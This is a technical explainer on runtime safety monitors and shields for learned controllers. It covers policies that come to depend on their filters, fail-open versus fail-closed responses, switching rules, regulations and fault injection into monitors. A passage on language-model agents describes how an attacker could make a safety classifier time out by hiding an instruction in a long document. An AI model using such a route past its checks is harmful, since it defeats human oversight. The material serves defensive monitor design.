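Suppose training behind the shield raises the warehouse vehicle's unsafe-proposal rate from 0.1% to 2%. The policy now makes 200 unsafe proposals a shift instead of 10, and a monitor that misses 1% of them lets through 2 a shift instead of 0.1. The chance that at least one gets through in a shift rises from 9.5% to 86%. Harm is still proportional to the miss rate, but each extra percentage point of misses adds twenty times as much harm as before.

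The change should show up in the monitor's log before anyone gets hurt. The monitor correctly stopped the vehicle about 10 times a shift with the old policy, and does so about 198 times a shift with the new one.

### Why the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) explains how a shield, which blocks unsafe actions, interferes with this. An unshielded agent that hits an obstacle loses reward and learns to avoid the action. If a shield blocks the action, the agent doesn't lose reward and can rate the unsafe action as highly as a safe one.

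*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) describes two problems with training a policy behind a safety filter. The first is action aliasing, where the filter turns many different proposals into the same executed action. If the warehouse vehicle proposes 1 m/s or 2 m/s towards a person and the filter brakes to a stop either way, the outcomes are identical, so training does not favour the slower proposal. The second is missing data. The filter keeps the robot out of near-collisions, so the policy gets no practice at escaping from them. If the monitor later misses a single unsafe action, the robot can end up in a state where the policy has never had to act, and the policy may then make more unsafe proposals.

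### What the learner records

After a correction, the training software can store either the policy's proposed action or the filter's substitute (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024, *Safety Filtering While Training*). If the policy proposes driving on with a person ahead and the filter stops the vehicle, storing the proposal pairs "drive on" with a safe stop. The policy then learns that driving on is safe there, which is true only while the filter works. On-policy methods have to store the proposal because they learn only from the current policy's own choices. Off-policy methods can learn from another controller's behaviour, so they can store the correction and treat the filter as an expert to copy.

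Storing the correction teaches the policy that braking works, but not what happens if it keeps driving. Many learning methods also estimate the value of actions missing from the record, so they can still overrate unsafe ones. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore used implicit Q-learning, which evaluates only recorded actions.

A shield can also hide unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, note that this requires a learning method that accepts a list of permitted actions. Replacing an unsafe action after the policy has chosen works with any learning method but can bias what the policy learns. Hiding unsafe actions avoids giving them false credit, but it leaves the policy's preferences about them untrained, and those preferences matter as soon as the shield stops.

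### Early comparisons with the shield on and off

In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to drive a simulated car along a curved road past stationary pedestrians. One network trained with a filter that could correct the steering, and another trained without it, for 6,000 episodes each. Each network then drove 200 test episodes per setting. In a further test, they shifted the pedestrians randomly, typically by 1.5 m in each direction.

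Könighofer and colleagues used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake loses if it crashes. The rewards encouraged the learning snake to cut off its opponent, which was risky. Each policy played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it.

| Test | Training | Shield on | Shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: episodes with a pedestrian hit | Without filter | 0% | 8.5% |
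| | With filter | 0% | 44% |
| Car, pedestrians shifted | Without filter | 0% | 34% |
| | With filter | 0% | 60% |
| Snake: games not won | Without shield | 8.7% | 13% |
| | With shield | 9.4% | 30% |

With the shield on, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same results, so an evaluator who tested only the complete system would have missed the dependence on the shield. When the shield was turned off, the car trained with it hit pedestrians five times as often, even though its reward included a term for keeping away from obstacles.

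The gap between the cars narrowed when the pedestrians moved, probably because the car trained without a filter had learned to avoid them mainly in familiar places. Each car result comes from a single trained network, so part of the difference could be luck. Könighofer and colleagues concluded that a shield should stay on during deployment whether or not the policy trained with one.

### Sudden and gradual removal

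*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent could learn to do without its shield. The researchers used six grid-based tasks with incomplete information, such as reaching a goal while avoiding robots that the agent could see only at short range. They kept the shield on for the first 1,000 training episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. At a probability of 0.9, the shield blocks about nine in ten unsafe choices, and the agent starts to experience the consequences of the rest.

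The table gives the average number of safety violations per task, with at most one violation per episode.

| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

The violation counts after learning are fairer to compare, because the shield still partly protected the gradual method during learning. In those counts, gradual removal led to 1% as many violations as sudden removal.

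In these tasks, unlike in the car and Snake tests, agents whose shield was suddenly removed also did better than agents trained without one. An agent that had not yet learned the tasks earned very little reward. In one task, an unshielded agent acting at random reached the goal about 1% of the time. A shield kept the agent going long enough to find the goal, so shielded training can produce a safer policy where unshielded training barely works.

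The agents in this study kept learning after the shield was removed. A vehicle in service usually runs a fixed policy, so a monitor failure would be like removing the shield suddenly, with no chance to adapt.

### Penalising the policy for being overridden

Gradual removal teaches through real violations, which makes it suitable mainly for simulation. A penalty can warn the policy without letting the unsafe action happen. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract an amount that grows with the size of the correction:

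$$R' = R - w\,\lVert u_{proposed} - u_{safe} \rVert^2.$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $u_{proposed}$ is the policy's action, $u_{safe}$ is the filter's corrected action and $w$ is the penalty weight.

They trained policies to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight, with the filter on. The score measures how closely the drone follows the path, and the maximum is 250. Each value is the average of five training runs.

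| Penalty weight $w$ | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

An engineer who tuned the penalty weight with the filter on would choose 1, but the drone could then barely fly its path without the filter. A weight of 10 lowers the score with the filter on by less than 2% and avoids the collapse in performance when the filter is off.

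However, every policy broke the safety limits when flying without the filter, even those that still scored well. Stronger penalties reduced the number of violations. The task encouraged violations because the path extended slightly beyond the permitted area.

Penalties helped less in Snake. Könighofer and colleagues deducted 100 points for each blocked action, the same as for losing a game. This raised wins without the shield from 698 to at most 776 in 1,000 games, fewer than the 870 won by the policy trained without a shield. The researchers suggest that the penalty came too early to be informative, since it applied to moves that might lead to a crash later rather than to the moves that caused one.

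In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the filter and the penalty. Their penalty depends on the size of the correction and on how far the proposal breaks the filter's safety condition. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in 1,000 random layouts without hitting obstacles or walls.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | not reported | 51.4% |
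| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than one with no safety training, which confirms the earlier findings on dependence. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the last column, because the difference between 91.9% and 92.7% is within the margin of error. Training with both the penalty and the filter prevented violations during learning, and it helped when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. Under those disturbances, success without the filter was 91.7% after training with both and 87.6% after training with the penalty alone. A real humanoid robot trained with both avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

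Gadipudi and colleagues found that this method works much worse for teams. They applied it to three simulated robots that controlled their acceleration and had to cross paths. Without the filter, the robots collided in 23% to 67% of episodes. With four obstacles, few robots reached their goals even when the filter was on. The penalty discourages a robot from approaching any safety boundary, and every route through a crowded crossing passes near one.

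### Practising near-collisions without having them

Gadipudi and colleagues instead filled the gap in the training data. Their software generates artificial states in which robots are close to obstacles or to each other and moving closer, so no robot has to enter a dangerous state, even in simulation. The software then computes the filter's response to each state and trains the policy to copy that response. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model or policy to reproduce another's output.

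They trained teams of three robots with a filter, then tested them without it for 300 episodes per setting. They also ran the same policies on teams of 16. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision.

| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, a standard method | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning from corrected actions | 8.0% | 100% |
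| Soft actor-critic and distillation | 0% | 13% |
| Corrected actions and distillation | 0% | 7% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2% |

Learning from corrected actions helped a lot in the familiar setting but not at all in the crowd, where the robots met situations missing from the record. Distillation helped more in both settings. Distillation alone gave the fewest collisions in the crowd, but only 93% of the robots reached their goals, versus almost 100% when the policy also learned from corrected actions.

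The paper also proves how imperfect copying affects safety. Let $h$ be the distance to the filter's safety boundary, and suppose the filter limits the closing speed to $\kappa h$, so the robot must slow down as it gets closer. If the policy never exceeds this limit by more than $\bar\nu$, a robot that starts on the safe side always satisfies

$$h \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa$ = 2 per second, an excess of 0.2 m/s takes the robot at most 10 cm past the boundary. If the boundary is 30 cm from contact, a collision is possible only when the excess reaches 0.6 m/s. Smaller copying errors can therefore use up part of this buffer, in proportion to their size, but can't cause a collision. The proof covers robots that can change velocity instantly. For robots that control acceleration, the researchers relied on tests, including 18 flights of three or five small drones without a filter.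 In 17 of them, every drone reached its goal without contact.

These tests would not reveal that a policy trained to copy the filter also learns its mistakes. If the filter misjudges half-hidden people, the policy will too, and most of its remaining unsafe proposals will be ones the monitor also misses.

### The case for a policy that relies on its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do not regard a policy's dependence on its filter as a problem if the filter stays on in service, and some designs assume that it will. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this view by proving that a policy trained and operated with a filter eventually performs as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind, if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the policy as little as possible. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through a filter and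 leaves safety out of the task reward, so the designer does not have to balance safety against task performance.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) provides the best evidence for this approach. Two four-legged robots each tried to reach the other's end of a small field, and a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The policy that trained with a filter and kept it won 76.5% of simulated games, while the next-best method won 56%. Adding the same filter to the competing policies after training raised their safety rates by up to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In some states, these policies kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them.

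So training without a filter does not guarantee a policy that rarely needs one. In this game an interruption could make a robot lose the match, so the policy trained with the filter may have learned to avoid overrides without an explicit penalty. But Wu and colleagues observed that the filter braked or steadied the robot near danger, so the policy did not have to learn to do this itself. The policy would lose that help in an outage, and they did not test it without the filter.

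The proof assumes a perfect filter and leaves imperfect ones as an open problem. The experiments used a learned filter. With it running, the robot avoided safety violations in 90% of the simulated games and in 17 of 20 trials against a human opponent.

Dependence is harmless only if the monitor is far more reliable than most. With the original warehouse policy, an average of 0.1 unsafe proposals get past the monitor each shift. To match that, the dependent policy would need a monitor that missed at most 0.05% of unsafe proposals. An outage covering 5 of the 10,000 decisions in a shift would reach that limit, even if the monitor were otherwise perfect. If the monitor were down 5% of the time and missed 1% of unsafe proposals the rest of the time, about 12 would get through each shift with the dependent policy, compared with 0.6 with the original.

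### From full removal to intermittent operation

The tests above that switch a filter off leave it off for the whole run, whereas a partly failed monitor still catches some unsafe proposals. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one pass can roughly relate the two cases. If a run has $n$ dangerous proposals on average, and each causes a collision unless the filter stops it, the chance of a collision is $1 - e^{-n}$ with the filter off and $1 - e^{-mn}$ with a filter that misses a share $m$ of these proposals.

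In the *ShieldNN* test, the 44% hit rate implies 0.58 dangerous proposals per run for the car that trained with the filter, and the 8.5% rate implies 0.09 for the other car. A filter that missed 10% of these proposals would allow hits in about 5.6% and 0.9% of runs. At the same 10% miss rate, the soft actor-critic policy for three robots, which had a 98.3% collision rate, would collide in about a third of runs. When full removal of the filter gives a collision rate near 100%, the result is little help in predicting partial failure, because 5 dangerous proposals per run would produce almost the same rate as 50.

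Outages usually last for a while, so random misses do not represent them. A short outage may do no harm, because the filter can return in time to act. The warehouse vehicle has a delay budget of 250 ms and a typical lag of 125 ms, so it could tolerate an outage of about 125 ms at the worst moment. During an outage of several minutes, every unsafe proposal goes through.

A full-removal test can also underestimate the harm in the first second of an outage, because an outage can begin at a worse moment than the test does. A dependent policy may spend much of its time pushing against the filter's boundary. If the filter stops while it is holding the vehicle back, the vehicle moves into danger at once, whereas a test that starts from a safe position gives the policy time and room to react.

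Carr and colleagues' gradual method gives the policy some experience of a shield that works only part of the time. If the shield is turned on or off separately at each step, the policy learns to cope with scattered misses. To prepare the policy for longer outages, a designer could switch the shield off for long stretches of simulated training, including moments when the shield would otherwise restrict the policy's actions.

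## Deciding what the system does when its monitor cannot be trusted

A policy that rarely proposes anything unsafe leaves more time to respond when the monitor fails, but someone still has to choose the response in advance. The system has to detect the fault. It can then carry on, restrict its speed or tasks, hand over to a person, or stop. It also needs a rule for returning to normal operation.

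*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying five things for every condition a system monitors: the assumption at stake, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. An entry for the warehouse vehicle might state that scanner data must be current, the controller checks the age of the latest scan every millisecond, the age limit is 180 ms, the brakes must take hold within another 70 ms, and the shift supervisor may restart the vehicle.

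### Checks on the monitor itself

| Check | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat, a regular "still running" message | A crash or lost connection | Wrong verdicts from a monitor that is still running |
| Deadline for each verdict | Late or missing verdicts | Prompt verdicts based on old data |
| Age of the sensor data | Old scans, a frozen sensor feed | Lag before the sensor stamps its data, clocks that disagree |
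| Test input with a known answer | A dead or badly miscalibrated monitor | A small rise in the miss rate |
| Comparison of two monitors | Drift or noise in one of them | Errors that both share |

The limit on data age must fit within the delay budget. The warehouse vehicle's brakes must take hold within 250 ms of an obstacle appearing, and switching and braking take up to 70 ms, so the vehicle must react before its latest scan is more than 180 ms old. In normal operation, a scan can be 160 ms old when the next verdict arrives, because scans come every 100 ms and each verdict takes up to 60 ms to compute and send. A limit below 160 ms would cause needless braking, and one above 180 ms would allow collisions. If the sensor's clock runs 30 ms ahead of the controller's, every scan looks 30 ms younger than it is, an error larger than the 20 ms margin between those two bounds.

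*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* gives each safety certificate an expiry time. The system switches to its stop behaviour when one sampling period or less remains. If the monitor crashes, its last certificate therefore expires instead of staying in force. The component that counts down the time must keep running after the crash.

Test inputs can reveal when a monitor responds on time but gives wrong verdicts. For example, software could insert an artificial obstacle into a scan and check that the monitor rejects the proposal to drive on. One test is enough to find a monitor that misses every obstacle, but a monitor that misses 10% of obstacles at random would pass a single test 90% of the time. Seeing at least one miss with 95% probability would take 29 tests. A real post at a known place beside the aisle would test the scanner as well as the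 monitor, whereas an artificial obstacle bypasses the scanner.

When two monitors disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises against simply averaging their readings. If one scanner detects a person 1.2 m away and another detects nothing closer than a shelf at 5 m, the average is 3.1 m, where neither scanner detected anything. Acting on the nearer reading is safer.

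Intervention counts can reveal slower changes. The warehouse monitor normally stops about 10 unsafe proposals a shift. If it starts missing half of them, it stops only about five. An alert for shifts with four or fewer interventions would go off in about 3% of shifts with a working monitor and 44% of shifts with the faulty one, so the alert would typically take two or three shifts to reveal the fault. By then, the monitor would probably have let through more than ten unsafe actions.

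### Choosing between failing open and failing closed

Once the system knows that it has no valid verdict, the choice depends on how dangerous it is to stop. Suppose an outage covers $n$ decisions, the policy's unsafe-proposal rate is $u$, and an unsafe action causes an accident with probability $r$. Let $q$ be the chance that stopping causes an equally bad accident. When the risks are small, stopping is safer if

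$$q < n \times u \times r.$$

Over an eight-hour shift, the warehouse vehicle makes an average of about 104 decisions every five minutes. If 0.1% of its proposed actions are unsafe and one in 20 unsafe actions causes an accident, driving through a five-minute outage has about a 0.5% chance of causing an accident. Stopping is safer unless its own chance of causing an accident is at least 1 in 200, for instance because a forklift might hit the stationary vehicle. That threshold rises to about 1 in 10 for the policy that depends on its monitor and proposes unsafe actions 2% of the time. It falls to about 1 in 58,000 for the original policy in a one-second outage. The system can't know at the start how long an outage will last, and outages may coincide with danger, so a designer should not rely on the average risk alone.

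A moving system that fails closed needs a fallback that works without the monitor. Blocking a command does not put the system in a safe state, because a vehicle keeps rolling and an aircraft keeps flying.

| System | Danger of failing open | Danger of simply blocking or stopping | A possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse vehicle | Hitting a person | Being struck from behind, blocking an exit | Brake until fresh data shows a clear path |
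| Aircraft in flight | Flying into terrain or traffic | Losing control, since it cannot stop in the air | Follow a route to landing that an earlier check found safe |
| Walking robot | Walking into a fall | Falling because the joints lock in mid-step | Switch to a balancing controller |
| Software agent | Sending data or deleting files unchecked | Leaving a job half finished | Pause before the next irreversible step |

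Developers have published little about what language-model agents do when a safety classifier times out. *The Alignment Flywheel* proposes blocking high-risk actions and letting lower-risk ones proceed with logging, but it doesn't show how deployed agents behave.

Failing open is especially risky in software because anyone who can slow the check down can bypass it. If a classifier has two seconds to respond and takes longer on longer text, an attacker could hide a harmful instruction in a very long document so that the check times out. Failing closed would turn the same attack into a loss of service, which is usually less harmful. But the agent still needs a safe place to pause. If it replaces a database by deleting the old copy and then writing the new one, a block between the two steps could lose the data, so the system should check both steps before it allows the first.

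### When stopping makes a robot fall

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests a fallback for a walking robot, the Unitree G1. The fallback is a balancing policy that tries to bring the robot to a stable standing position. The monitor is a neural network that predicts whether the policy could do this within three seconds, and a second estimate measures how unfamiliar the robot's state is. The robot switches to balancing if recovery looks doubtful, or if the state is so unfamiliar that the prediction may be unreliable. It then keeps balancing until it stands still.

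The main difficulty was collecting training examples near the limit of recovery. Ordinary simulated walks rarely reached such states, and placing the robot in them directly could make its body overlap with the ground. The researchers therefore trained a second policy to push the robot into unfamiliar states while avoiding those already known to be hopeless. After hard pushes, the monitor then recognised 89% of recoverable states, up from 67%.

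The simulations covered 4,096 walks per setting, with pushes to the pelvis, torso or foot. The healthy policy walked normally, while the degraded one had severe sensor noise and blackouts.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Runs with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.15 s | 3.0% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
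| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.15 s | 41.2% | 13.3% | 94.4% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

Switching to the balancing policy prevented more than half of the degraded policy's falls at every push length. The benefit for the healthy policy was smaller, and the difference for 0.15-second pushes could be due to chance. The monitor predicted all of the healthy policy's falls, so the remaining ones happened because the balancing policy could not recover in time. Preventing them would take an earlier switch or a better fallback policy.

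The degraded policy lost most of its availability. Without pushes, 93% of its runs included a switch, although only 35% ended in a fall when the monitor was off. At least 58% of runs were interrupted when the robot would have stayed up without the switch. That may be acceptable for a prototype, but not for a robot that has to complete tasks.

Under the hardest pushes, the monitor confidently predicted failure an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. Feng and colleagues suggest using this time to reduce the harm from the fall. It is not the time available to prevent the fall, because by then the monitor has predicted that balancing will almost certainly fail.

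The experiment degraded the walking policy but did not test a failing monitor. On a real robot, a sensor fault could affect the walking policy, the monitor and the balancing policy at once, in which case the fallback would probably prevent fewer falls. The team also ran the system on a real G1 but reported no fall rates for those runs.

### Slowing down to avoid a needless stop

A restricted mode keeps part of the system working within limits that its remaining checks can support. For the warehouse vehicle, slowing from 2 m/s to 1 m/s increases the delay budget fivefold. At 1 m/s the vehicle needs only 0.25 m to stop, so a trigger distance of 1.5 m leaves 1.25 seconds to react.

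The vehicle can't slow to 1 m/s and continue without data, though. If an obstacle appeared just after the last good scan, the vehicle would cover half a metre before its brakes took hold and another 0.75 m while slowing to 1 m/s, leaving only the 0.25 m it needs to stop. It should therefore keep braking until a fresh scan shows the path is clear. After one skipped scan, the next verdict arrives within 260 ms, about 10 ms after the brakes take hold, so the vehicle barely slows.

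Handing over to a person takes much longer. If a remote operator needs five seconds to understand the situation, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels 10 m in that time, so it has to brake before handing over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends telling the operator the system's state, the hazard, the available actions and the time left to respond, and recording when control changes hands.

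A system can also stop less often if it has another monitor to rely on. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace design for aircraft on the ground. A neural network uses camera images to follow the centre line of a taxiway or runway. Three monitors estimate how far the aircraft is from the line, one using satellite positioning, one using conventional image processing and one using inertial sensors. The system uses the satellite monitor by default, switches to the image-processing monitor if the satellite signal is missing or less accurate, and switches to the inertial monitor if neither of the others is available.

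The system commands normal speed, a slowdown or a halt, depending on the estimated and predicted distance from the line. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. A fourth monitor checks whether the current images resemble the training data, which helps the system decide when to resume after a slowdown or halt.

The inertial monitor can cover only short gaps because its errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration becomes a position error of 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute. The aircraft should therefore slow down as soon as it loses both other monitors, even though it still has a valid estimate.

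In simulated demonstrations, Cofer deliberately used poorly trained networks, such as one trained only on morning images and tested in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The presentation does not report how many needless stops occurred with one monitor or with several, so the size of the benefit from using several is unclear.

*Synergistic Simplex* reduces needless stops by letting the monitor use the learned driving system's lane detector. In an earlier version, a lidar-based safety layer braked for any nearby obstacle that the learned system had missed, even if the obstacle was in the next lane. The newer version brakes fully for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

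The researchers tested each version 10 times per scenario in a driving simulator, with the learned system made to miss a stationary obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, while both safety layers always stopped the car in time. With the obstacle in the next lane, no version crashed, but the older design finished only one of its 10 runs because it kept braking to a halt, while the newer design finished seven. The newer design's successful runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the learned system alone.

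Before braking, the safety layer can also send the obstacle's position to the planner and request a new plan. With this option, the car finished 29 of 39 runs in a separate simulator, because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough. No experiment combined the two improvements.

All these tests assumed working sensors and correct lane detection. They show how to avoid needless stops when the monitor is working properly, but the added context creates a new way to fail. If the lane detector wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, the car releases the throttle when it should brake.

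### Staying in the fallback or returning control

A latching system stays in its fallback after a switch, either permanently or until someone resets it. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the system stores a sequence of commands that would bring it back to a region where its backup controller is safe. If the main controller fails to provide a new valid sequence, the system runs the stored one and then stays with the backup controller.

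Latching prevents a faulty monitor from repeatedly handing control back, but it means that even a brief fault requires a reset. The warehouse scanner produces 288,000 scans in an eight-hour shift. If it skips one in 10,000, the vehicle would latch about 29 times a shift. At two minutes each, the resets would take almost an hour.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives two rules for returning control to a neural network. The first returns control only if a simulation of the network's behaviour over a set number of steps triggers no new switch to the fallback. The second returns control only once the system is far enough from the states where such a switch would happen. (The published formula uses the distance to the farthest of these states, but the rule needs the distance to the nearest.) Both rules are stricter than the condition for leaving the fallback region,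 so they prevent the system from switching straight back to the fallback.

Phan and colleagues point out that the choice of return rule doesn't affect safety, because the monitor still checks every action after the return, but this is true only while the monitor works. If the monitor's own failure caused the switch, a rule that relies on the monitor's judgement could return control too early. The warehouse vehicle could instead require several seconds of fresh scans and a series of correct answers to test inputs. After a few failed restarts, a person should inspect it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts, since repeated attempts can add wear and delay.

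The Neural Simplex design also retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The network keeps proposing actions, but the software only simulates their effects and penalises those from which the fallback could not recover. The researchers compared penalties with learning from the fallback's corrections during the initial training of networks to balance a pendulum. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, every run by the networks trained on corrections included an unrecoverable proposal, while the networks trained with penalties made none. Like a policy that copies its filter, the network would learn the mistakes of a miscalibrated monitor.

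When a system has several fallbacks, Jäger and colleagues' method excludes any that cannot guarantee recovery under current conditions, then chooses the one with the fastest guaranteed recovery. This returns control to the main controller as soon as possible. The system can also switch fallbacks during recovery if another becomes better.

A system that returns to the safe region does not always regain its guarantee. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), which optimises when a robot switches to recovery, does not count a later return to the region if the robot has already lost its certificate. Drifting out and back in by chance does not show that a robot can recover reliably.

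### How rapid switching causes harm

Switching back and forth can make a system unsafe even if both controllers work well on their own. Suppose each controller has its own measure of how far the system is from its target. The measure shrinks at a rate $\lambda$ while that controller runs, but can grow by a factor of up to $\mu$ at a switch, because the next controller weighs the errors differently. After one switch and a stay of $T$ seconds, the error measure is at most

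$$\mu e^{-\lambda T}$$

times its previous value. The error is sure to shrink only if $T > \ln(\mu)/\lambda$. With $\mu = 4$ and $\lambda = 2$ per second, the minimum stay, or dwell time, is 0.69 seconds. If the system switches every 0.3 seconds, the error could more than double each time.

A designer has to know the system's dynamics to calculate this time. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) covers systems that must learn their dynamics while they operate. Its method estimates a minimum dwell time from the data so far, limits the error in that estimate, and uses a fallback controller while the dynamics are still too uncertain.

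Rapid switching mainly weakens the warehouse vehicle's braking. If noise makes the monitor reject and accept the same proposal on alternate scans, each braking command lasts 100 ms. The brakes may need 60 ms to engage, so the vehicle brakes for only 40 ms in every 200. Even if it never speeds up in between, its average deceleration drops from 2 to 0.4 m/s², and its stopping distance grows from 1 m to 5 m.

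Separate thresholds prevent this. The vehicle could start braking when an obstacle is 1.5 m away and release the brakes only when the path is clear for at least 2 m. Requiring the system to stay in the fallback for a minimum time would also help. The learned policy should not have a minimum time, because a rule that kept it in control for 0.69 seconds would exceed the vehicle's delay budget of 0.25 seconds.

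*Recoverability, Not Invariance* sets the switching time partly by how abrupt the handover would be. It weighs the difference between the old and new commands against how well the robot could recover and how much the switch would help. For a robot carrying a load, switching slightly earlier and more smoothly may be safer than switching suddenly at the last moment.

### What standards and regulations require

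ASTM F3269-17 is a standard practice for limiting the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions, such as neural networks. According to Cofer, its developers wanted the US aviation regulator to accept monitors built to the standard as sufficient protection, so that manufacturers could update the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. This makes the monitor's health especially important, because the regulator would rely on the monitor to contain software that changes after approval.

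The UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on road vehicles on June 24, 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers therefore have to justify many of their own limits, such as how long a vehicle may drive without a valid verdict from its monitor.

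Amendments from June 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, call for a description of how each automated driving feature responds to failures, including its fallback, its redundant or diverse systems, and any functions it removes. When a vehicle cannot continue, it seeks a stable state, often a stop. The UN rules call this state a "mitigated risk condition", while other rules call it a "minimal risk condition".

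The place where the vehicle stops also matters. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment by an engineering standards body on the draft rules, notes that manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other traffic on the way there. Under that draft, a car that stopped on a railway crossing could count as a successful fallback. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes guidance that vehicles must aim to stop in a safe and legal place, whether or not the design relies on a person to take over.

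China's new standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, if the person in a conditionally automated vehicle fails to take over, the vehicle must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes it unsafe to reach the roadside. A monitor fault that leaves the side of the vehicle unwatched could rule out the preferred stop, so the system needs to identify which part of its coverage it has lost as well as detect the fault.

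## Testing by injecting faults into the monitor

Engineers deliberately inject faults into the monitor to test whether the planned response to each fault works and how severe a fault the system can tolerate.

### Where to put the fault

A monitor can have faults in its inputs, computation, or verdict, in its link to the switch, or in the fallback it relies on. The table gives one way to inject each kind of fault at each of these points in the warehouse vehicle.

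| Point | Noise | Delay | Threshold error | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Random error in each distance | Replay old scans | Make every distance 10 cm too long | Blank out one side of the scan |
| Computation | Flip bits in memory | Load the processor | Assume the brakes are new | Crash the program |
| Verdict | Turn random rejections into approvals | Hold each verdict back | Move the alarm threshold | Send no verdict |
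| Link | Corrupt messages | Queue messages | Accept messages that are too old | Drop messages |
| Fallback | Vary the braking force | Engage the brakes late | Brake less hard than planned | Disconnect the brakes |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds alert overload, in which a monitor raises more alarms than its operators can handle. A tester can create it by increasing the false-alarm rate until operators respond too slowly or stop responding.

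Injecting a fault should leave the rest of the system unchanged. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which tests software agents built on language models, places its injectors between an agent and whatever the agent calls, including its guardrail checks. The agent's logic stays the same, so one injector works across five systems. The injector logs each fault that fires in a separate record hidden from the fault detector. Without this record, a tester can't distinguish a fault that did no harm from one that never fired.

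Software updates can also keep a monitor from working, without deliberate fault injection. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) studies 18 cases in which an agent's software kept running but safety-relevant information did not reach its monitor, or did not reach the decision the monitor was meant to control. It proposes running a small test before and after a change to check that a known event is still visible to the monitor and still leads to a block or other intervention.

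### Faults in the monitor and faults in the policy

Most fault-injection studies corrupt the learned policy, its commands or the sensors that feed it. They measure how often the policy leads to unsafe situations, and sometimes how well a working monitor handles them, but not what happens when the monitor itself is faulty.

The warehouse policy proposes something unsafe in only one decision out of 1,000, so a tester who broke the monitor and let the vehicle drive around would learn little. It is better to force an unsafe proposal in every run, then multiply the resulting miss rate by the number of unsafe proposals expected in service to estimate how many the broken monitor would miss. If the policy and the monitor share a scanner, the tester should corrupt the monitor's copy of the data, then the policy's copy, then both.

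### Healthy, degraded and absent

Each scenario should run with the monitor healthy, degraded and absent. The shield-removal experiments compared the two extremes, which set the scale for everything in between. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) did the same for a learned robot-arm policy. Collisions occurred in 65.6% of episodes without the shield and 27.3% with it, while task success barely moved (62.9% and 61.4%). A degraded version could then be scored by how much of that protection it keeps:

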